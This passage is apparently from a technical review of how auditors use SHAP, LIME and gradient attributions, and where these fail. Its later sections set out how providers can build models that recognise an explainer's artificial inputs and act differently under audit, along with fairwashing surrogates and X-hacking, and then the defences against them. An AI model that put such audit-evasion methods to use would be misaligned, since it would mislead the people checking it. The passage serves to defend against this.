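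### Average cases and trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, and training may never produce a valley or a peak. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often an auditor would be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages, and they defend the worst-case standard by pointing out that statisticians apply it to ordinary significance tests.

For a range of baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of simple models of the form a·tⁿ − t, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the applicant is at t = 1. For example, if n = 2, a = 1, and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, then the output at t = 1 is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.6. The attribution is therefore −0.6, although the output is rising with a slope of 1 at t = 1.

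With that baseline, about 30% of the signs are wrong. Always answering "falling" would be wrong 31% of the time, since 69% of the models are falling at t = 1. The attribution is negative for every falling model and positive for just 2% of the rising ones. Even averaged over the models, sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.02. The figures would differ for other families of models, and the attributions would be much more accurate for linear ones.

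Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained models on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image collections. For each, they trained ten neural networks with different seeds and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether one could predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over slightly altered inputs) sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

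The results on direction probably understate how well SHAP indicates direction. The experiment took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, which is an unreliable inference even for a linear model. If a model adds one point per $1,000 of income and the baseline is $40,000, an applicant with $30,000 gets −10 and one with $50,000 gets +10, although more income would raise the output for both. An auditor who divides each score by the applicant's income minus the baseline gets the correct effect of +1 per $1,000 for both. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no applicant is then below it.

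The sensitivity results are more damaging because auditors do take a near-zero score as a sign that the model ignores a feature. But any feature whose value equals the baseline also scores zero.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has named

Auditors also use attributions to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran an early test of this practice by planting shortcuts in image data. In a set of hand X-rays labelled by bone age, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. In other versions the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to new images and measured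 how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10%.

Attribution maps from four gradient methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to one that highlights only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On dog photographs, maps from plain gradients averaged 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

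An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. On such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from shortcut networks with maps from sound ones and concluded that the maps did not clearly indicate a shortcut. The maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But retraining alone can also change a map, and an auditor with a single network has no sound network to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works across types of explainer, and argues that some explainers may detect unknown shortcuts. Even if they do, someone would still have to recognise the shortcut in the map.

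Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps but weren't warned about shortcuts, it was 3, compared with 4 for a sound classifier. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, though not enough to reject the classifier, and adding a warning didn't lower the median further. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, got the warning and saw importance scores for named concepts instead of pixels.

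Attributions have nevertheless exposed real shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, taking positive images from one source and negative images from another. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the labels that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

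DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the change was not simply a result of pasting in a patch. Testing on data from new hospitals could not have replaced this work, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also existed in that data.

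Choosing suitable features can reveal even a nearly invisible shortcut. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a system that finds manufacturing defects by comparing each photo with photos of flawless products. The pixel scores mostly highlighted the defects, but some highlighted the background. When the researchers also broke the scores down by spatial frequency, they found that the background part came mainly from very fine detail. To confirm this, they switched to image-resizing software that smooths such detail away, and the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. Frequency scores might also have helped reveal the blurred backgrounds that pixel scores missed.

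### Finding biased predictions and choosing the fairer model

Direct tests are easier with text because an auditor can replace one word with another. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that detect hate speech in online comments. They measured bias in a prediction by replacing words that name a group, such as "black" with "white", and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether the attributions of those words in the original comment predicted this change.

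The better attribution methods could identify which individual predictions relied on bias. The team took 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on comments that mention race. They flagged the half in which the group words had the largest gradient scores. Swapping these words changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half. Asking Qwen3-4B which predictions relied on bias worked far worse. It flagged only 86, and these were less biased on average than the rest.

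This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows attributions to work well on particular models. Also, the most successful methods were gradient methods that measure the size of a word's effect but not its direction, and occlusion, rather than the standard methods that obey the sum rule. Occlusion removes a word and records the change, so it is already close to a direct test.

Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models, which is the task of a lender with many equally accurate candidates. The candidates included seven versions of BERT (an older language model) and four ways of prompting Qwen3-4B. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues ranked them by the average attribution of the group words. No attribution method consistently ranked them as well as the swap test did on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments. The swap test ranked the prompted versions perfectly. The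 researchers suggest that scores from different models aren't comparable because methods for reducing bias also alter the attributions.

The swap test had an advantage because the team judged success by the same measure on new comments. But an auditor who can say exactly what to measure has the same advantage, and the swap test often takes less computation. However, neither attributions nor fairness measurements on the validation set predicted differences in error rates between groups better than chance.

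### Testing a dependence claim directly

A lender's auditor can directly test the claim that no change of postcode would move an applicant's score by more than one point. If the lender serves 500 postcodes, the auditor runs the model on all 500 for each applicant, keeps everything else fixed, and reports the largest change. The result is exact for those applicants. KernelSHAP can need about 100,000 model calls for one applicant, which would be enough to test 200 applicants this way.

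A numerical feature has too many values to try them all, so the auditor needs to know a limit L on how much the output can change per unit of the feature. Let δ be the width of the range to test and ε the smallest change that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries n random values in the range and reports dependence if the output ever rises above its starting level. If the model ignores the feature, the test never gives a false alarm. If the output rises by at least ε somewhere, the test detects this with probability

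1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

An output that has risen by ε stays above its starting level for a distance of ε/L on either side, so the random values have a window of width 2ε/L to fall in. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each value has a 40% chance of falling in the window, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of five does.

If several features can change together, a query must fall within the window for every one of them. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%. This estimate is too optimistic if the output changes only near the edge of the range, because half of the window then lies outside the range. If that happens for all ten features, the chance per query falls to 0.2¹⁰ and the test needs about 22 million queries. An evenly spaced grid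 avoids this problem. With three values per feature, every point in the range is close enough to a grid point that 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries are certain to detect a change of size ε.

With 20 features, the grid would need 3.5 billion queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no way of choosing queries avoids this exponential growth. The auditor also needs a limit on L. Querying a black box can't establish one, so the provider has to prove it or the auditor has to assume it.

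In images, it can be hard to change one thing and nothing else. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray, and uses it to test whether diagnostic models change their predictions for other diseases. Adding a lung mass raised the predictions of one model, Ark+, for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. Two radiologists judged about 93% of the edited images realistic. But for most of the other conditions the tool was supposed to add, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of images, so some of the increase in predictions of an enlarged heart was probably correct. Edited inputs may also resemble no real case, which a dishonest provider can exploit.

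Finding no effect isn't always conclusive either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) finds that SHAP rankings of a language model's internal features disagree with measured causal effects. It also cautions that a deletion may shift activity across many features, each by too little to detect, so a test that finds no responsible feature doesn't prove that there is none.

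The main limitation of direct tests is that they cover only what the auditor thinks to check. When a model has several hundred features, attributions can still help the auditor choose what to test, as the maps did for the COVID-19 networks. A misleading attribution wastes one test, but the auditor may never test a feature that the attributions miss.

### Measuring what an explanation adds to a decision

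Attributions are worth paying for if they lead to better verdicts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to measure this. Let s be the unknown fact, a the verdict, and u(a, s) how good that verdict is if s is true. The value of a piece of evidence is

E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | evidence ) ] − maxₐ E( u(a, s) )

which is the expected result of the best decisions with the evidence minus that of the best decision without it.

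Suppose one in five of the credit models lenders submit relies on postcode, and the auditor scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Without evidence, the auditor does best by passing every model, which is right 80% of the time. If attributions flag 70% of the models that rely on postcode and 10% of the others, failing only the flagged models is right 86% of the time, so the attributions raise the expected score by 0.06. A perfect direct test would raise it by 0.20. If attributions instead flag 30% of both kinds, sensitivity is 0.3 and specificity is 0.7, which add up to 1. A flagged model is then no more likely than any other to rely on postcode, so the attributions don't help the auditor, no matter how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

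Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person who already has the features and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. This result applies to decisions about a case, such as whether a patient has a disease, but not to questions about an unknown model, because the explanation then also depends on which model produced it. In the example with one feature, the input is 2 and the output is 1 for all three models, but their gradients differ.

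People don't make full use of the information they have, so Guo and colleagues also measure how much an explanation could add to people's own judgements, and how much it actually improves their performance in a randomised experiment. They reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME highlights improved accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words improved it by 7 (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have come from the attributions. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, no kind of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and a pilot study without explanations could have shown this in advance.

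Guo and colleagues also tried a small audit. The judge, a language model standing in for people, had to decide whether a model had trained on toxic comments, using a list of the internal features that mattered most for a given input. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they improved the judge's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five features improved it by 4. Because the judge wasn't human and had only two models to tell apart, the result is weak evidence about human auditors.

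An audit firm could run a similar experiment with its own staff. It would train some credit models to rely on postcode and others not to, and confirm the difference with direct tests, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag. It would then randomly assign auditors to see real attributions, scrambled attributions or none, and compare their verdicts. It would need about 600 verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct verdicts from 80% to 86%.

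## Detecting a model built to mislead the explainer

Attributions can mislead an auditor even when the provider is honest. A dishonest provider can also submit a model that treats real applicants one way and an explainer's artificial inputs another, so the auditor learns only how it treats the artificial inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them.

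### Why an explainer's inputs are easy to recognise

With ten features and one background row, SHAP runs the model on 1,024 inputs, and all but two of them mix the applicant's values with the row's. Some mixtures are plausible, but many break the links between features. In an example from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, SHAP keeps the size of a large house but takes the price from another row, which can create a mansion at the price of a cottage. LIME has the same problem because it adds random noise to each feature separately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) plotted the COMPAS records with LIME's altered copies, and the two groups were distributed very differently even with all the features compressed into two dimensions.

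An attribution therefore mostly describes outputs that no real person will receive, which is why the twin models can get conflicting attributions. The sum rule partly protects SHAP by tying the total of the scores to the applicant's real output. But the model's outputs on the mixtures determine how SHAP divides that total among the features.

### What Slack and colleagues measured

Slack and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They started with classifiers that decided by race or gender alone, made versions intended to hide this from LIME or from SHAP, and explained the decisions on held-out cases:

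| Data | Real basis of the decisions | LIME put a harmless feature first | SHAP no longer put the real basis first | SHAP-aimed model made the original decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 borrowers) | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

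The harmless feature was invented for the first two datasets and was the loan rate as a percentage of income in the third. The models aimed at LIME made the original decision in every case, so their explanations were false.

The results for SHAP are weaker than they look, because the models built to fool it changed some real decisions, so a provider using one would have lost some of the discrimination it wanted to hide. Suppose the invented feature takes its two values equally often. A rule based on it would then give the same decision as the racial rule half the time by chance. If 25% of the decisions on communities changed, the model must have applied the harmless rule to about half of them, and for those SHAP's explanation naming the harmless feature was correct. By the same reasoning, the model applied the harmless rule to about 18% of the COMPAS defendants, which leaves at least 66%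 with a misleading explanation.

SHAP also did better when the harmless rule combined two invented features. Race was then displaced as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the sum rule, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one stands out.

Changing the explainer's settings did not help detect the misleading models. On COMPAS, the models misled LIME equally well when Slack and colleagues varied the neighbourhood size or distance measure, and misled SHAP equally well with 5 or 15 background clusters instead of 10. With an all-zero background, they misled SHAP even more. Switching to another explainer was more useful, since models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, although those built to mislead SHAP also misled LIME to varying degrees.

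Counting outcomes by group would have exposed all the original classifiers. The one for COMPAS, for example, rated every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The experiment therefore shows that attributions can miss extreme discrimination, but not that a whole audit would miss it. A model that used race only to settle close cases would be harder to detect by counting.

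An auditor can estimate in advance how easily a model could mislead the explainer by checking how well a classifier can tell the explainer's inputs from real records. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect separation. On COMPAS, SHAP explanations gradually began to miss the model's use of race at a score of about 0.45. LIME was fooled only at higher scores and became very vulnerable above 0.8. If the auditor's own inputs are that easy to recognise, a LIME explanation that shows no reliance on a sensitive feature such as race is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

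### Gradient explanations

Gradients don't need artificial inputs, but they measure how the output would change if the input moved slightly, and most such moves lead away from the data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that if real data vary in far fewer directions than there are input features, any classifier has a counterpart with the same outputs on all real data and almost any chosen gradient explanation. In image experiments, they produced networks whose explanations resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

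Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which real data vary. In one example, a lender gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1. Taxes are always 40% of income, so adding them as an input creates a redundancy similar to that of the twin features. A manipulated model can then make the same decisions while its explanation points to income and taxes. After the correction, both the honest and the manipulated model get 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes.

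In the image experiments, the corrected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate, even for networks trained to manipulate them. But the auditor has to estimate the directions from data, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for the CIFAR-10 images.

### Scoring an explanation against real cases

Another defence is to test the explanation itself. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that the features an explanation ranks highest should be the ones that best predict the model's output. Their method, AXE, checks this using only real records. Suppose an explanation ranks debts highest for a refused applicant. AXE finds, say, the five other applicants with the most similar debts, ignoring their other features, and looks at the model's decisions for them. If the model also refused most of them, debts have predicted the decision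 correctly. The AXE score is the share of applicants for whom the prediction is correct.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with data in four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever x1 is positive. For a case at (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on x1 are in the two right-hand clusters, where the model always outputs 1, so an explanation that names x1 scores about 1. The nearest neighbours on x2 are in the two upper clusters, where the model outputs 1 half the time, so an explanation that names x2 scores about 0.5.

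The older checks alter the features listed in an explanation and measure the change in output. In this example, small changes to x1 have no effect at (2, 2), because the output stays at 1 until x1 falls below zero. Larger changes affect the output, but they are more likely to produce inputs unlike any in the data. These checks therefore have much the same weakness as the explainers they are supposed to test.

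To test whether AXE could detect deception, Rawal and colleagues recreated Slack and colleagues' models in ten versions. For each, they compared explanations that correctly ranked race or gender first with false ones that ranked a harmless decoy first. AXE scored the correct explanations higher for all ten models, at 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for the false ones. A check that altered the top features failed for three of the models, and one that altered the remaining features failed for seven.

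Even those figures overstate how well the first of the two older checks did, because it passed whenever it scored race or gender above the decoys, whether or not other features scored higher. It gave race or gender the highest score for only four of the ten models, while AXE did so for all ten.

The test was still easy, because each model depended on a single feature that predicted its output almost perfectly. A lender's model might instead decide 95% of cases by debts and the rest by race. Debts alone would then predict nearly all its decisions, while race would predict them little better than a guess. AXE would correctly score an explanation that ranks debts first higher than one that ranks race first, and the auditor could miss the use of race altogether.

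AXE scores also need a baseline. In the German data, 69% of the borrowers are men, so always guessing the outcome the model gives to men would be right about 69% of the time. The decoys there scored 0.68 and 0.69, so they carried almost no information.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

Since LIME and SHAP fail under different conditions, combining them might be safer than using either alone. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, first repeated the COMPAS experiment, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. This product, SHLIME, identified the real basis of the decisions with an accuracy above 0.8 until the model's F1 score for recognising artificial inputs reached about 0.75. Accuracy then declined gradually.

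In Chauhan and colleagues' replication, LIME also began to fail at about 0.75, so SHLIME's advantage is mainly that it gets worse more slowly. They acknowledge that they did not test SHLIME against a model designed to mislead it. Their experiment shows that deceptions aimed at one explainer work less well on a mixture of two, which the earlier results on switching explainers already suggested.

Multiplying the scores also creates problems. In one COMPAS explanation that Slack and colleagues report, the deception changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0.0. When LIME's score for race is zero, SHLIME's is also zero, however high SHAP's score is. Multiplying also loses the direction of an effect, because the product of two negative scores is positive. SHAP values can be negative, as they are for most features of a refused applicant, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying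 between 0 and 1.

Reporting the LIME and SHAP scores side by side and investigating large differences would be more informative. Most of these differences will have a harmless cause, because the two methods also often disagree about models that were not built to mislead.

### Restricting the inputs to realistic ones

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried to make the explainer's inputs harder to recognise. They replaced the random changes in LIME and SHAP with artificial records from data generators that had learned how features go together in the training data, so that a large house, for example, would usually have a high price. They tested three generators and assumed that a dishonest provider could use them too, so they also prepared the manipulated models for realistic inputs.

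Under those conditions, the best two programs made LIME considerably better at detecting the use of race on COMPAS and of gender on German Credit. They failed on Communities and Crime, where many features are linked exactly, such as the shares of ethnic groups in a town, which must add up to 100%. The programs probably didn't reproduce such links well enough, and a record whose shares add up to 110% is easy to recognise as artificial.

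SHAP also improved but remained easier to mislead than LIME. It still combines the applicant's features with features from a generated record, and the combination can be unrealistic even if both records are realistic. IME, an older method of estimating Shapley values, was the hardest to mislead, even without the new programs.

For models not built to mislead, the change barely affected SHAP scores but altered LIME scores considerably, so an auditor can't compare the new LIME scores with earlier ones. The auditor also needs the training data to generate the records, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to it. They add that if the deception fails in even a few explanations, that would be enough to raise suspicion. This is reasonable if the auditor follows up each such explanation with a direct test, since explanations of models not built to mislead also vary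 from run to run.

A more radical option is to send no new inputs at all. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit a single additive formula to decisions that the model has already made:

output ≈ F( G + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features j )

G is the starting guess when nothing is known about the applicant, and F turns the total into a probability where necessary. During fitting, the method hides a random selection of features, so that each fⱼ shows how much knowing feature j should change a prediction of the model's output. In each of ten experiments with models built to mislead LIME or SHAP, the method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six experiments it did so in all cases. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception.

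The method can also include facts that the model never sees. If a lender's model leaves out race, for example, an auditor could add race to the records and check whether it helps to predict the decisions. Rawal and colleagues did this for a language model that screened CVs for IT jobs, and found that race, gender and political orientation had negligible importance. They also argue that the method suits regulators under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, who can see a system's outputs on existing data but can't always submit inputs of their own.

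A feature that doesn't help predict the output may still affect it. In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues transformed diabetes data so that age had no correlation with the disease, and trained a model on the result. Their method gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They see this as an advantage of their method, because they wanted to learn about diabetes. But an auditor wants to learn about the model. Its output may well change with age when everything else stays fixed, and if it does, SHAP and LIME were right to give age some importance.

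### The dilemma on the twin features

Checks that use only real data can't be misled by a model's behaviour on artificial inputs, because they never look at it. For the same reason, they can't distinguish model A = x1 from model B = x2 when x1 and x2 are equal in every record:

- **AXE** finds the same neighbours whether it searches on x1 or on x2. An explanation that names income and one that names the neighbourhood index get the same score, for both models.
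- **Rule of Thumb** gives (4/3, 4/3) to both models at (2, 2), if it hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error. (These scores add up to more than the output of 2, because each feature also has to serve as a predictor when the other is hidden.)
- **Corrected gradients** are (0.5, 0.5) for both models, since real applicants vary only in the direction in which both features rise together.

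No method that uses only the real records and the models' outputs on them can distinguish A from B, because A and B give the same output on every real record.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) defends two principles that conflict in this case. One is that explanations should reveal when equally accurate models work differently inside. The other is that they should not depend on how a model behaves off the data. A and B work differently inside, but their outputs differ only off the data, so no explanation based on outputs can satisfy both principles.

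A single artificial input, such as (2, −1), can distinguish the two models, but a model built to mislead the auditor can treat such inputs differently. For example, a model D could return A's output when the two features differ by more than 1, and B's output otherwise. To explain D's score at (2, 2) with the baseline (0, 0), SHAP evaluates D at (2, 0) and (0, 2), gets A's outputs, and reports attributions of (2, 0). D therefore appears to use only income. When the lender later expands into a region where incomes and neighbourhoods match less closely, an applicant at (2, 1.2) gets a score of 1.2, which is B's output.

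The attribution (2, 0) correctly summarizes D's outputs on SHAP's inputs, but the auditor wrongly assumes that D treats small mismatches like large ones. Checks on the existing records would also miss D, because it is identical to A and B on those records. To catch it, the auditor has to test the small mismatches that future applicants are likely to have.

When the two features aren't exact copies, their values may differ enough in some existing records to help compare the models. Suppose both features are normally distributed with variance 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the values differ by more than 0.5 for about 2,600 of 10,000 applicants, which is plenty for comparing the models on real cases. If the correlation is 0.99, they differ by that much for only about 4 applicants.

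Using both kinds of check can reveal deception that neither would establish alone. In the German experiments, gender predicted the manipulated models' decisions almost perfectly, yet SHAP usually ranked another feature first. Such a conflict is hard to explain innocently if no other input closely tracks gender. With twin features, however, the two checks can disagree even about an honest model. SHAP gives honest model A (2, 0), for example, while Rule of Thumb gives it (4/3, 4/3). Before suspecting the provider, the auditor should therefore check how well the other inputs predict the sensitive feature.

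The right check depends on the claim:

| Check | Claim it can serve | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting real decisions by group | Output claim | Which inputs the model uses |
| AXE or Rule of Thumb on real records | Output claim about which features predict the decisions | The difference between a feature and its twin |
| LIME or SHAP with realistic inputs | Dependence claim for changes that could really occur | Deception where features are tightly linked |
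| Standard LIME or SHAP | Dependence claim averaged over mostly artificial inputs | Different behaviour on real applicants |
| Direct test | Dependence claim for the inputs tested | Different behaviour on all other inputs |

None of these methods supports a training claim, because they all examine one finished model. To support a reason claim about a new region, the auditor needs inputs that are outside the current data but will occur once the model is used there. Another lender's records from that region would be a good source. They contain the mismatches that occur there, and because they describe real people, they would be harder for a dishonest model to detect as test inputs.

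## Limiting the provider's choice of model and explanation

A lender can pass an audit by training many ordinary models, explaining each one in several ways, and submitting the combination that looks best, without building anything as contrived as model D. Suppose 5% of the equally accurate models from its training procedure make postcode look unimportant. If the lender trains 60 models, it has a 95% chance of getting at least one such model (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

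Searching like this isn't always deceptive. A lender that finds a model like A = x1 this way can truthfully say that the model ignores the neighbourhood index, but not that its procedure generally produces such models, since it had to discard dozens of others.

### Choosing the explanation

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that term for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company keeps its model secret and shows the auditor a surrogate, a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model's decisions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

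(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model decide differently. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and β and λ are weights. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, the researchers picked the one that agreed with it most often:

| Data | Gap in the model's decisions | Gap in the rule list's decisions | Agreement |
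|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranked sex as the second most important feature of the income model ranked it last for the rule list.

A surrogate can agree with the model on most decisions and still hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a third of applicants are women and the model's approval rate is 13 points higher for men. A surrogate can close the gap by switching 13% of the women from rejected to approved. Those women are 4.3% of all applicants, so the surrogate still matches more than 95% of the model's decisions.

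*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiment to four datasets, four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the model still matched more than 81% of its decisions on COMPAS and more than 90% on the other three datasets. The credit card default dataset is a weak test because its models had unfairness gaps of at most 4 points to begin with. The match was about as close for people the company had not used to build the surrogate, and often for a different model trained on the same data. An auditor therefore can't rely on new cases or a model update to expose the surrogate, but an auditor who has the model's own decisions can count them by group and ignore the surrogate.

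A provider can also choose among explanations that are all technically correct. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe three ways to do this without changing the model or the data: switch to another explainer, change its settings, or rerun a randomized explainer until it gives a convenient result. Rerunning is the hardest to notice because the format of the explanation stays the same. It could also be effective, since Hwang and colleagues found in their experiments that the leading feature for many borrowers changed between runs of SHAP.

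Goethals and colleagues illustrate the provider's choice of explanation with counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would have led to a different decision. They ran ten algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. One found no explanation. Some programs let the user specify which features may change, so a lender that leaves out sex and age will never produce an explanation that mentions them. Besides hiding discrimination, Goethals and colleagues suggest that providers might also use explanations to advertise products or discourage applicants they don't want.

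### Choosing the model

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) studied a provider who chooses the model instead. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying many statistical analyses and reporting only those with a significant result. Automated machine learning makes the equivalent search easy because the software tries different model types, settings and ways of preparing the data on its own.

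The researchers used 23 public datasets. For each, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted its most important feature by average absolute SHAP value. They then ran the search software for an hour to look for models that were more accurate than the forest but had that feature outside the top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets. For about another third, nearly all the more accurate models met this condition. On a heart disease dataset, the search also found more accurate models that reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

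That search optimised only for accuracy. When it also had to minimise the feature's SHAP value, it found a qualifying model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. A credit approval dataset took 2 minutes 17 seconds, and the German credit data took 55 minutes.

These figures probably overstate how much choice a provider has among equivalent models. A random forest with default settings is an easy benchmark, and a model that beats it may still be much less accurate than the best. The SHAP values also came from only 50 background rows and 100 test cases, so sampling noise may have moved some features out of the top three.

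Sharma and colleagues call a model "defensible" if it performs at least as well as the baseline. In a longer search covering 92 features, they found no defensible model for 20 of them and took this as a sign that those features resist manipulation. But the search may instead have failed to match the forest's accuracy in those 20 cases.

They trace the provider's freedom to features that carry overlapping information, such as the twin features. They add that if all features are independent, nobody can change the SHAP values without losing accuracy. This claim is too strong when the auditor tolerates a small loss of accuracy, because the formula from Laberge and colleagues shows that attributions can then change even when features are uncorrelated.

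To detect X-hacking, an auditor could run a similar search, plot the explanations of all the models it finds, and see where the provider's explanation falls. An explanation far in the tail would be suspicious, but some honest providers' explanations will also fall there by chance. The plot also depends on which models the auditor's search covers. Sharma and colleagues report no known case of X-hacking in practice.

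### Do explanations help when interests conflict?

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, to a finished model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the provider's freedom to choose the model and explanation makes these explanations useless to anyone whose interests oppose the provider's. Developers debugging their own model can benefit from having several explanations because they want the most informative one, but a bank that has refused a loan wants the one that is hardest to contest.

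They argue that a refused applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision or do better next time only if it is true, but that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. The explanation depends on the explainer, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference data, all of which the provider chooses. An examiner has to query the model to check the explanation, and could test the model's decisions directly with the same access, which makes the explanation redundant. In their view, even full access to the code doesn't help, because there is no correct explanation to compare with the provider's.

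Several small experiments support the claim about choice. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a case where they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. In an artificial example with two groups of people, using one group instead of both as the reference data moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

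Even without a unique reason, an explanation need not be arbitrary, because each SHAP value has exactly one correct answer once the model, the baseline and the way of filling in absent features are fixed. If the auditor fixes everything except the model, the provider keeps only one of its four choices. Attributions can also help an auditor who can query the model, by suggesting what to test. *XAudit* (2022) finds that explanations can considerably reduce the average number of queries an audit needs, though the reduction varies greatly with the kind of explanation. It leaves incorrect explanations, the kind a hostile provider would supply, to future work.

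The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms and insist only that the examiner design and run them. Their objection is convincing against explanations that the provider selects, which are all that most refused applicants will ever get, but much weaker against attributions that an auditor computes and follows up with direct tests.

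### What an auditor can guarantee with limited queries

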